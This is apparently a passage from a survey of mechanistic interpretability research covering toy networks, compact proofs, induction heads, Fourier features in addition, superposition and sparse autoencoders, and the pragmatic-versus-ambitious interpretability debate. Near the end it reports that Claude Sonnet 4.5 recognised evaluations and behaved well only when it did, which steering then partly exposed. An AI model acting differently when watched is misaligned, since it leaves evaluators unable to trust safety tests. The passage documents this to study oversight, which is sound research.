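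One reader of the AlgZoo announcement found that the summed inputs to four neurons are close to a weighted combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The formula explained about 99% of the variance overall and 95% in some subsets. It does not show how the network's weights produce this behaviour, and the reader had not yet examined ten of the neurons or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

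Martin Keane set all inputs except the largest two to zero, and accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests the mistakes come from smaller numbers interfering with the comparison. He also found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy. The network seems to encode the answer differently depending on which of the two numbers comes first. Once we know which neurons are active at each step, the calculation is linear, so Keane could combine all the steps into a single matrix and study that.

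Hilton, a researcher at ARC, asked whether this argument could be turned into an estimate of the model's accuracy. That would require deducing the relevant correlations from the weights, whereas Keane had observed them by running the network. In a later comment, Hilton called the readers' progress "fairly marginal" and said he recalled no other specific work on these models in the previous six months, so the challenge of matching sampling on the 432-parameter network still appears to be open.

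### Good estimates without a readable algorithm

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it. They start from the known distribution of inputs and approximate how each layer changes it. They track the mean and variance of each neuron, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for greater precision, how larger groups do.

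For sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, their best method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor equal to the width, if the required precision is high enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an even larger advantage for rare outputs.

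Passing ARC's test therefore does not require an algorithm that a person could write down, since a random network has not learned one. ARC expects that explanations of real networks could be as large and hard to read as the networks themselves, and wants a program to use them. The AlgZoo announcement describes ARC's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. Someone who wants to know which algorithm a toy model learned would still have to extract it from the estimate.

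The method also does not yet work for trained networks. It treats the activations as nearly Gaussian (following a bell curve) and tracks only the simplest deviations, but training can make particular, more complicated relationships among neurons important. ARC hopes to record these relationships during training and pass the record to the estimator as advice. The second-largest-number networks are recurrent as well as trained, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because they reuse the same weights at every step, which makes unexpected structure more likely.

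### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Unlike an estimate, which can be wrong without anyone noticing, the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be very low.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

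The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If nothing else affected the attention, the inputs 10, 9, 5 and 3 would give 77% to the 10, 22% to the 9, and almost nothing to the others. The inputs 10, 9, 9 and 9 are a harder case, because the three 9s together would receive 47% and the 10 only 53%. If the multiplier were below 3, the three 9s together would receive more attention than the 10.

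Gross and colleagues worked out this mechanism in one network, then used weight measurements to confirm that it also describes the other 150. Networks trained on this task are therefore more alike than the modular-addition networks were, at least at this level of description. The architecture may partly explain this, since a single head without an MLP has few other ways to compare four numbers.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a particular calculation on the weights never gives a result above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is the calculation itself for one network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They created 102 strategies, of which these four show the range:

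| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| also simplify the attention scores and the direct path from input to output | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and requires no understanding of how it works. The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations. It relies on attention taking an average. Leaving aside the positions of the largest and last numbers, if the network is right when the other positions all hold the largest number and when they all hold one smaller number, it is also right when they hold a mixture. The proof therefore has to cover only the largest number, the last number and one other, in the least favourable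 order.

The shorter proofs use the model's mechanism. Attention depends mainly on the size of a number and very little on which number comes last, so a proof can check these influences separately instead of in every combination. This takes fewer operations but gives a weaker guarantee, because the proof has to assume the worst case for each part.

For example, suppose one part of a network adds y to the right answer's lead and another part subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that considers the parts separately has to add their worst values, 0 and −10, so it can guarantee only −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the shared part from one term to the other before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the third proof in the table would guarantee 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

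### Why unexplained noise weakens a proof

An explanation can usually omit parts of a network with little loss of accuracy because their effects are small and partly cancel. But we can't assume in a proof that they cancel. If 32 error terms are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 6 in either direction, but a proof has to cover a sum as large as 32. The gap between the typical and the worst case can grow when the result passes through further calculations.

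Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. The product is close to a very simple matrix that ranks numbers by size, and its largest component is about 620 times as strong as the next, so approximating the product directly causes little error. But when they approximated each matrix separately to save operations, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

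A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that it is right but hard to prove without a lot of computation. Some of the evidence points to a wrong or incomplete explanation. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple form that the explanation describes. The clearest of these relationships accounted for 41% of the variance. Gross and colleagues were also unable to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, which they attribute partly to not knowing how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

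*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity together. Yip and colleagues calculated error limits of the same kind for modular addition. Such guarantees are far too weak to certify networks that make almost no mistakes, but they are useful for comparing explanations, because a better explanation should give a stronger guarantee for the same number of operations.

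ARC supported the work by Gross and colleagues but doubts that proofs can ever cover large networks. Proving a guarantee requires ruling out every harmful coincidence, and it is very hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, mathematicians have not proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though nobody has found a reason to expect anything else. ARC would instead assume there is no further structure until someone points it out, and then revise the estimate.

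*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) applied this approach to the transformers that find the largest number. Wu approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and according to ARC, his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees did. But the estimates are not guaranteed, and would be wrong if a network's errors were correlated for a reason nobody had noticed, whereas a proof would have allowed for that.

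### Networks with a planted mechanism

Researchers can use estimates and proofs to evaluate an existing explanation. To test whether the tools that produce explanations are reliable, they need networks whose mechanism they already know.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler for this purpose, which translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP marks every x with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. For the input "x a x x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Because researchers know where each step takes place, they can check whether an interpretability tool finds the right components.

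In a compiled network, each variable in the program has its own directions in the residual stream. Trained networks often use overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues studied superposition in compiled networks by compressing the residual stream so that the variables had to share dimensions. A tool that works only on the uncompressed version may fail on trained networks.

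*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses training to make planted networks more natural. The researchers choose an algorithm and decide which components should carry out its steps. During training, they perform interchange interventions and penalise the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's prediction. They add a second penalty when components outside the chosen circuit affect the output, because the chosen components can pass every interchange test while others also influence the answer, as in the enlarged counting network. Gupta and colleagues used the collection, which includes a version of the indirect object identification circuit, to compare automatic circuit-finding methods.

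Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, tried circuit tracing, a newer tool, on a mechanism known from earlier research. Circuit tracing replaces parts of a language model with substitutes that are easier to read, then follows how these influence one another. A mechanism known from earlier research provides a less reliable check than a planted one. If the tool and the earlier account disagree, either could be wrong, as the competing explanations of the permutation networks showed.

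Planted networks may also be easier to explain than trained ones. In ARC's hand-built solution for lists of ten numbers, the neurons have clear roles, whereas the trained network has fewer neurons, dense connections and more errors. A tool could identify every step of the hand-built solution and still fail to explain most of the trained network. The networks in *InterpBench* are closer to ordinary ones because they are also trained, but the penalties push all the relevant computation into one circuit. Ordinary training doesn't do this, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small illustrate. A tool that fails on planted networks is therefore unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but success on them is weaker evidence that a tool will work on other networks.

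## Looking for small-model mechanisms in language models

ARC studies small networks mainly to develop its methods. Other researchers study them because they expect to find the same mechanisms in language models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka connect this expectation to the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks.

To test that idea, researchers need a prediction that could prove false in a pretrained model. They have drawn several from small models, including predictions about attention heads that continue repeated patterns, waves that represent numbers, and overlapping directions that store more features than a layer has dimensions.

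### How two attention heads continue a pattern

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Given the tokens "plum desk owl plum", an induction head raises the score of "desk", because "desk" came after "plum" the last time. This takes two heads in successive layers:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token into the residual stream. The stream at "desk" now also contains the information that "plum" came before.
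2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the last position from the current token, "plum". It computes its keys from what the first head wrote.
3. The query matches the key at "desk", so the induction head attends there. Its OV part copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "desk".

| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Match with the query "plum" |
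|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | nothing | no |
| 2 | desk | plum | yes |
| 3 | owl | desk | no |
| 4 | plum | owl | no |

In a one-layer model, a head can compute each position's key only from that position's token, so it could find the earlier "plum" but not the word after it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers.

If this explanation is right, the heads should work on any tokens, including ones that never occur together in real text. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The explanation also implies that the QK weights should give high scores to identical tokens and the OV weights should copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of all the induction heads in the model they analysed.

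These small transformers learned from ordinary text, as larger language models do, so the two differ in architecture but not in the kind of training. Their induction heads are therefore more likely to appear in a larger model than are mechanisms from a network trained only on modular addition.

### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. They could not yet read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. Such heads formed in every model with more than one layer.

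A behavioural definition can cover more than one algorithm. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second "plum" to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one to that position and attends to position 2, which holds "desk". The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small also includes previous-token heads, so the model may use both mechanisms. GPT-2 thus shows the behaviour found in two-layer models but may share only part of their algorithm.

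Olsson and colleagues also proposed a much broader hypothesis, that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, perhaps by matching passages that are similar but not identical. In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text it has already read, and they measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

One line of evidence was that induction heads formed early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, in the same period that the improvement grew from less than 0.15 to roughly 0.4. The improvement is measured in natural logarithms, so 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in a text as near the beginning. In the one-layer model, the heads never formed and the improvement remained small.

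Olsson and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation for the timing. Models might learn at that point to make heads in different layers work together, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. Those other mechanisms might account for some of the improvement.

They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

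new key at position j = s · key at j + (1 − s) · key at j − 1

Training sets the share s, which lies between 0 and 1. If s is close to 0, the key at "desk" describes "plum", and a single layer can do what otherwise takes two. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. These results are stronger evidence than timing alone, but they do not show that larger models rely on induction heads for everything they learn from context.

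Ablation gave the clearest result. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. They rated their best evidence for each claim as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| induction heads contribute | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
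| they contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives examples from large models of heads that do more than copy. In a 40-layer model, one head that met the definition of an induction head also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model had to predict the number, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. These examples make the hypothesis plausible for large models, but a few selected heads can't show how much in-context learning induction heads account for.

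### How their role has changed since 2025

In-context learning also commonly refers to few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several examples of a task, such as "tall: short, hot: cold, big:", and the model has to continue with "small". Researchers later found heads whose output encodes the task, here "give the opposite". Adding this output, called a function vector, to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

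In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

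Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by each measure and found no overlap in seven of the models and 5% to 15% overlap in the rest. But the two scores are correlated, which affects ablation results. When the researchers removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. When they removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, the drop in models with over a billion parameters was about the same as for random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

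The result was different for the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished this measure from few-shot learning, so their evidence still supports a role for induction heads in predicting later text, but not the common view that these heads drive few-shot learning.

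Studying only very small models would have hidden the problem. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the difference appeared in larger models.

Induction heads also emerged earlier in training than function-vector heads. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, but the researchers never saw the opposite change. They suggest that induction heads are a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective one. One could test this by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

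Induction heads remain useful in long texts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters to models that gain layers during training or reuse some of their layers. It finds that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot learning in all three. But the harm from removing function-vector heads mostly levels off after the early tokens, while the harm from removing induction heads keeps growing through a context of 4,096 tokens. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually does more harm.

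Induction heads can also depend on more than a single previous-token head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studies sequences where the next token depends on a hidden context. The researchers found heads that carry information about this context. When they set those heads' outputs to zero, both the model's accuracy and the induction heads' attention got worse. Zeroing the same number of other heads reduced accuracy much less. The two-head mechanism is therefore only part of what such a task requires.

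Minimal tasks still help explain how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used one with a modified transformer. They proved that training changes the weights only within a 19-dimensional space, and found in experiments that three of these dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length. These results don't show how much a large model relies on induction heads.

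### Waves in ordinary addition

The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed represents numbers as waves. A language model may not do the same, because it learns to add ordinary numbers and its training text contains very little addition modulo 113.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers between 0 and 260. Each possible answer is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole sum at once. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 99.74% of the questions it had not seen in training.

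To follow the calculation, they applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum, so the model approximates the sum before it computes the exact value.

They then did the same with the output of each attention layer and each MLP, and used a Fourier transform to find waves in the resulting scores. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers, a wave with a period of 2. Over the whole test set, the strongest short waves in the last 15 layers had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. All four repeat every ten numbers, so they depend only on the last digit, and a network that added modulo 10 could use the same waves.

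Long waves are needed to tell 108 from 98 or 118, which have the same last digit, but they barely separate neighboring numbers. Of two waves that peak at 108, one with a period of 520 gives 109 a score of 0.99993, while one with a period of 2 gives it −1. Zhou and colleagues call the role of the long waves approximation and the role of the short waves classification. In the example, the five largest waves in the final logits were enough to pick out 108.

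Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs the waves seen in its layers' outputs by filtering out either the long or the short ones, with the boundary at a period of about 10. Removing the long waves from all attention layers did no harm, and neither did removing the short waves from all MLPs. They conclude that the attention layers mainly work out the last digit and the MLPs mainly estimate the size. The filtering was necessary because a wave can appear in a layer's output without the model needing it. For example, the even-number pattern in layer 33 was clearly visible in an MLP, even though the model could do without the MLPs' short waves.

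So the prediction that language models use waves was right, but the mechanism in GPT-2-XL is only partly the same as in the small network. In the small network, the MLP did much of the multiplication that modular addition requires, while in GPT-2-XL the attention layers contribute most of the modular part. GPT-2-XL also has to estimate the size of the answer, which modular addition does not require. The filters show which waves the model depends on but not how it combines the waves for the two inputs, so they could not, for example, distinguish a Clock from a Pizza.

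Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on a minimal task, addition alone, starting from random weights. This model relied only on long waves and was less accurate. When they gave it the token embeddings of a pretrained model, it reached perfect accuracy on the test questions. The embeddings of many pretrained models already contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which the models must have learned from text.

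Here, reducing the objective to a single computation produced a different solution from the pretrained model's. A researcher who studied only the network trained from scratch might have concluded that transformers add by estimating. The small modular-addition network was a better predictor of the pretrained model's solution even though its task was less similar, perhaps because its answers can't be approximated. A sum that is off by one is nearly right in size but falls in a different place in a modular pattern.

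### Rotations, heuristics and parallel paths

Zhou and colleagues report the same waves in pretrained models that they only prompted with arithmetic problems, which addresses the objection that fine-tuning might have created them. Other researchers have since examined such models in more detail.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a line along which numbers increase. By intervening on the activations, they found that the models use this helix for addition. They propose that the models rotate it as the Clock does. They did not establish exactly how a model turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

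Nikankin and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied individual neurons in several language models, including Llama-3-8B, and found that many respond to simple patterns, such as an answer in a certain range or a number that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern. They argue that the model gets most of its accuracy from many such neurons together, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than from a single general algorithm.

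Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths for adding 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. The model combines the two results to get 95.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires for sums between 90 and 100 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, but it could also be a neuron that receives a long wave and fires only near its peak. A neuron that fires for sums ending in 5 could likewise respond to waves that repeat every ten numbers. McCracken and colleagues observed something similar in modular addition, where a neuron driven by a wave is active on a set of neighbours around a circle. The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble the approximation and classification in GPT-2-XL.

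Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons form an organised whole. If a model rotates a helix, neurons for different ranges should perform versions of the same calculation, with phases spread over the circle. If it uses a bag of heuristics, the neurons could cover the sums unevenly, and the model could get some wrong because few neurons respond to them. One could test this by deriving each neuron's expected response from the helix and checking whether deviations from it explain the model's mistakes.

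The studies also examined different models, ranges of numbers and types of components. A description of how numbers are arranged in the residual stream and a description of what single neurons do with them can both be correct. Showing a contradiction would require the two methods to give different predictions for the same intervention on the same model.

### Five features in two dimensions

Circuit tracing relies on a tool developed from work on another toy model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied one possible cause of polysemantic neurons in a network small enough to draw.

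The network receives a list x of feature values and has to reproduce it after squeezing it through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features:

hidden layer = Wx
output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. Multiplying the hidden vector by Wᵀ gives its dot product with each of these directions, and the i-th result is used to recover feature i. Any other active feature whose direction overlaps with direction i adds interference to that result. Adding the constant b and applying the ReLU can set small amounts of interference to zero.

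The network had five features to represent in two dimensions, which have room for only two perpendicular directions. After training, it represented only the two most important features when most features were active at once. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

A version made by hand shows why this depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is usually zero. Let every feature be either 0 or 1. Place the five directions 72 degrees apart, give each a length of about 1.2, and set every entry of b to −0.45. The outputs are then:

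| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the model reconstructs it perfectly. When two neighbouring features are active together, it reconstructs both too strongly. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both disappear from the output and feature 2, which lies between them, appears instead.

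Whether this is worth it depends on how often features coincide. The alternative is to store two features exactly and output a constant best guess for the other three. The average squared error, added over all five features, is:

| Chance that a feature is active | Two stored exactly | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |

The pentagon has about a fifth of the error when features are rare, but twice the error when they are common. A network that minimises its error should therefore use overlapping directions only when features are rare.

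This predicts that language models represent many more features than they have dimensions, since most concepts are irrelevant to most pieces of text. If only a few features are active at a time, one should be able to recover them by looking for directions that explain each activation with as few terms as possible.

### From the pentagon to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions. It is a separate small network that learns to reproduce the activations at one place in a language model. Its middle layer is much wider than the activations themselves, and a penalty keeps most of that layer at zero. Barez and colleagues give the standard objective, which training makes as small as possible:

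(activation − reconstruction)² + λ · sum of the feature strengths

The squared term is summed over all dimensions. A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer or weaker features. Each unit in the middle layer has a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers interpret the unit by looking at the text that activates it most.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have found millions of features in language models, and many are easier to interpret than single neurons. Changing some of these features changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Researchers have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and published sets of SAEs for the Gemma and Llama families.

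This success is good evidence that the search is useful but weaker evidence for superposition. Barez and colleagues regard superposition in large language models as an unconfirmed hypothesis, because methods of this kind can find interpretable features even without superposition, and polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

The pentagon shows why an SAE may fail to find the right features. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1. The sum of their directions is 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. An SAE that had learned all five directions could reproduce this activation with features 1 and 3 or with feature 2 alone. The penalty is 2λ for the first option and 0.62λ for the second, so it favours the wrong explanation.

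This is an identifiability problem like the one Méloux and colleagues found in XOR networks. One can provably recover the true directions if they are close enough to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues consider that condition unlikely to hold in large language models, where many features are related. To meet the condition, one recent approach fine-tunes the language model together with an SAE whose directions must be perpendicular. Activations then have a unique description, but it describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

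By 2026, researchers knew of several other problems with SAEs:

- Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds often share fewer than half their features, although common and clear features tend to be stable.
- A specific feature can take over part of a general one. A feature for words starting with S may stay silent on "short" because a feature for the word "short" responds instead.
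- In poorly tuned SAEs, 10% to 50% of the features almost never activate.
- Better scores for reconstruction and sparsity do not reliably lead to better results in practical uses.

When researchers know which concept they want to detect and have labelled examples, simpler methods often do better than SAEs. A linear probe, which learns a single direction separating texts with the concept from texts without it, has outperformed SAEs at this task. SAEs are useful for exploration, since a probe can't find a concept that nobody thought of. Barez and colleagues recommend presenting SAE features as one approximate way to break down the activations, not as the model's true features.

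The cross-layer transcoder, the tool behind Anthropic's circuit tracing, has related limits. Unlike an SAE, which reproduces activations, it reproduces the outputs of the MLPs from sparse features in the same and earlier layers. When researchers replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model in this way, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. To trace a single prompt, they add corrections that make the match exact and hold the attention patterns fixed. The two paths for 36 + 59 therefore describe how features interact given those attention patterns, but do not explain why the model attended where it did.

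Researchers have also tried to prevent superposition. An early attempt replaced the usual activation function in MLPs with one that makes strongly active neurons suppress the others. More neurons became interpretable, but the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength, and a subsequent layer normalisation could amplify them again. More recent work sets most of a transformer's weights to zero during training. The resulting circuits are much smaller, but the models perform worse for their size, and the method has been hard to extend beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

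### What transfer and failure show

In all these cases, the toy model gave researchers a hypothesis and a way to test it. Elhage and colleagues' repeated random sequences became the standard test for induction heads. The Fourier transform, which had uncovered the modular-addition algorithm, also showed the short-period waves in GPT-2-XL. These positive results are informative because both tests could have come out negative.

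But the tools can make transfer look more complete than it is, because a Fourier transform represents any data as waves and an SAE always returns sparse features. The network that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch helps guard against this, much as a network with random weights would, because the same analysis found no short waves in it.

Evidence that one claim about a small model also holds in large models supports only that claim. Induction heads exist in large models, but the claim that they drive few-shot learning there failed a separate test. Elhage and colleagues' explanation of how the heads work in the two-layer model still holds. The result shows that a mechanism's importance in a small model is a poor guide to its importance in a large one, which can learn additional mechanisms later in training.

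A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the mechanism may be absent or may take a form that the test misses. For example, a search of GPT-2 only for induction heads that read from a previous-token head could miss those that work by shifting positions. Researchers can try the test on networks in which they have planted the mechanism, but this only shows whether it detects the forms they thought to plant.

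## Trading simplicity for realism

The networks that researchers have explained most fully are too small to do anything useful, and researchers disagree about how much studying them helps in understanding language models. Some have looked for settings that are more realistic than modular addition but simpler than an ordinary language model.

### Objections to toy models

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper considers mechanistic interpretability relatively unproductive. He blames this partly on toy problems, hand-picked models and tasks, and a lack of scalability. Hand-picking is a problem because researchers who choose their own task tend to choose one whose solution they can recognise, as they could with modular addition.

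Defenders reply that sciences usually start with convenient cases. Gregor Mendel studied heredity in peas because he could isolate and count their traits, although peas are a tiny part of biology. A network that computes a Boolean formula is similarly convenient because a researcher can check whether it follows the formula's natural structure or takes a shortcut. This justifies starting with easy tasks, but researchers who publish only their successes will still overestimate their methods. Testing methods on a shared set of networks that nobody has explained yet, such as ARC's *AlgZoo*, is a better safeguard against this.

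Researchers usually defend toy problems as a cheap way to screen out methods that won't scale. A new method needs many rounds of improvement before anyone will spend much on it, and researchers can discard it if it fails on a small network. This assumes that a method that fails on a small model will also fail on a large one, which is usually reasonable because large models add difficulties and remove few. But some methods are designed to detect things that small models lack. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of attention heads, for example, would have shown little if they had tested only their smallest model. Success on a small network also doesn't show that a method will scale.

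Nanda has criticised researchers who build elegant theories on toy models and never check them in the language models they care about. His own case for toy language models depended on such checks. Defenders of toy models can agree with him and still argue for starting with a small network, because a researcher can't compare an explanation with every input in a larger one. She can then test a precise prediction in a larger model, as happened with induction heads and with the use of waves to do addition.

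### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

This dispute became part of a wider one in December 2025, when Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on a "proxy task", a test on current models that stands in for the real goal.

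Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had only a rough idea of how the model worked, and sparse autoencoders, despite years of effort, did no better than this simple method.

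For exploratory research, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends settings that resemble important aspects of future systems. It excludes toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small because researchers could too easily end up studying quirks that do not generalise. The DeepMind team accepts that good projects are possible in these settings but holds them to a higher standard. By this measure, even GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found their circuit, is too artificial, although many researchers treat it as the realistic alternative to a toy model.

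One reader objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that demanding measurable benefits steers people away from such discoveries. The team concedes that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But they think basic science already attracts more people than its value justifies, and they advise pausing after about two weeks to check whether a line of work is producing anything. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the tests themselves, because methods that aim at understanding require more resources but are judged by the same score as methods that skip it. The work that survives may therefore be whatever scored well rather than what explained the most.

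A few days later, Leo Gao (2025) defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. He compares full understanding to stepping through a program with a debugger instead of guessing what it does from scattered printed messages. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. A fix that works for unknown reasons may then stop working without warning, whereas someone who knows why it works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

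Gao argues that this goal can be measured too. Researchers can describe when each neuron should be active, replace its real activations with predictions from that description, and measure how much worse the model gets. According to him, every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and tighten them over time.

In reply, one reader argued that no person can keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network, the same difficulty that made ARC doubt proofs. Gao plans to begin with small models. He thinks an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, an early language model, would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Another reader wanted to start even smaller, by fully understanding one-layer models before moving on to two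 layers and then four.

The two sides disagree more about goals than about evidence. The DeepMind team counts making predictions about a model as a valid proxy task, including testing it with hand-written inputs designed to make it fail in the way an explanation implies. Gao's team has run such tests on a small model trained on realistic data.

### Graded database queries

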